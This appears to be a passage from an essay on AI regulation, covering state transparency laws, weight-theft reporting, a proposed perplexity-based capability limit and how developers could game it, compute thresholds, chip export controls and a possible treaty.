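Testing matters most just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release. Under the California and New York definitions, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a transparency report no later than the release, but doesn't need anyone to approve the report.

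The same laws do surprisingly little about the theft of model weights. The first version of New York's law required large developers to report the theft or escape of a frontier model's weights if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In the replacement, as in SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief could have distributed any number of copies.

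Strengthening the targets of an attack works regardless of where the attacker got a model. Puri suggests protecting the materials, laboratories and sensitive datasets that an attack would require, and better educating the public about AI-assisted fraud. The drawback is that somebody has to find each weak point and pay to protect it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading companies agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Such a limit wouldn't loosen as training got cheaper, because it would apply to the model's performance instead of the computation used to train it.

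Kaplan argued that because perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He also argued that they could game the limit easily. For example, flattening a model's probabilities slightly would raise its perplexity without changing which token is most likely. Perplexity therefore looks unsuitable as the only measure. It would be even less useful for cheap hardware, because a small model trained specifically for hacking could predict ordinary text badly and stay well within any limit, and its developer might not have signed the agreement.

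### Which rules fail first

Limits on computing power have already failed to prevent fraud, propaganda and fake images, because the necessary models run on laptops. Fixed training thresholds are likely to be the next limits to fail to catch dangerous models. They will still identify the companies that spend the most on training, which helps reveal new dangers early. But as a given ability takes less compute to train, more of the models that have it will fall below the threshold, and many distilled models are below it from the start.

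Export controls on chips should remain effective for longer. A better method helps both a company with 100,000 chips and one with 750, so restricting the number of chips can preserve a lead even as both companies' models improve. The controls are useful against a rival that wants to train at the frontier or run millions of copies, but not against an attacker who needs only one copy of a published model.

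The proposed treaty could still work if inference ran on cheap hardware, as long as nobody had trained a catastrophically dangerous model. A single leak of such a model would defeat most of the treaty's purpose, even if every data centre were perfectly supervised. Tests before release are less fragile, since regulators can still stop the next model after one failure, but they also require few enough developers to supervise. If training needed only a gaming card, both approaches would fail, and governments would have to rely on defences such as screening DNA orders, which don't depend on what computer an attacker uses.
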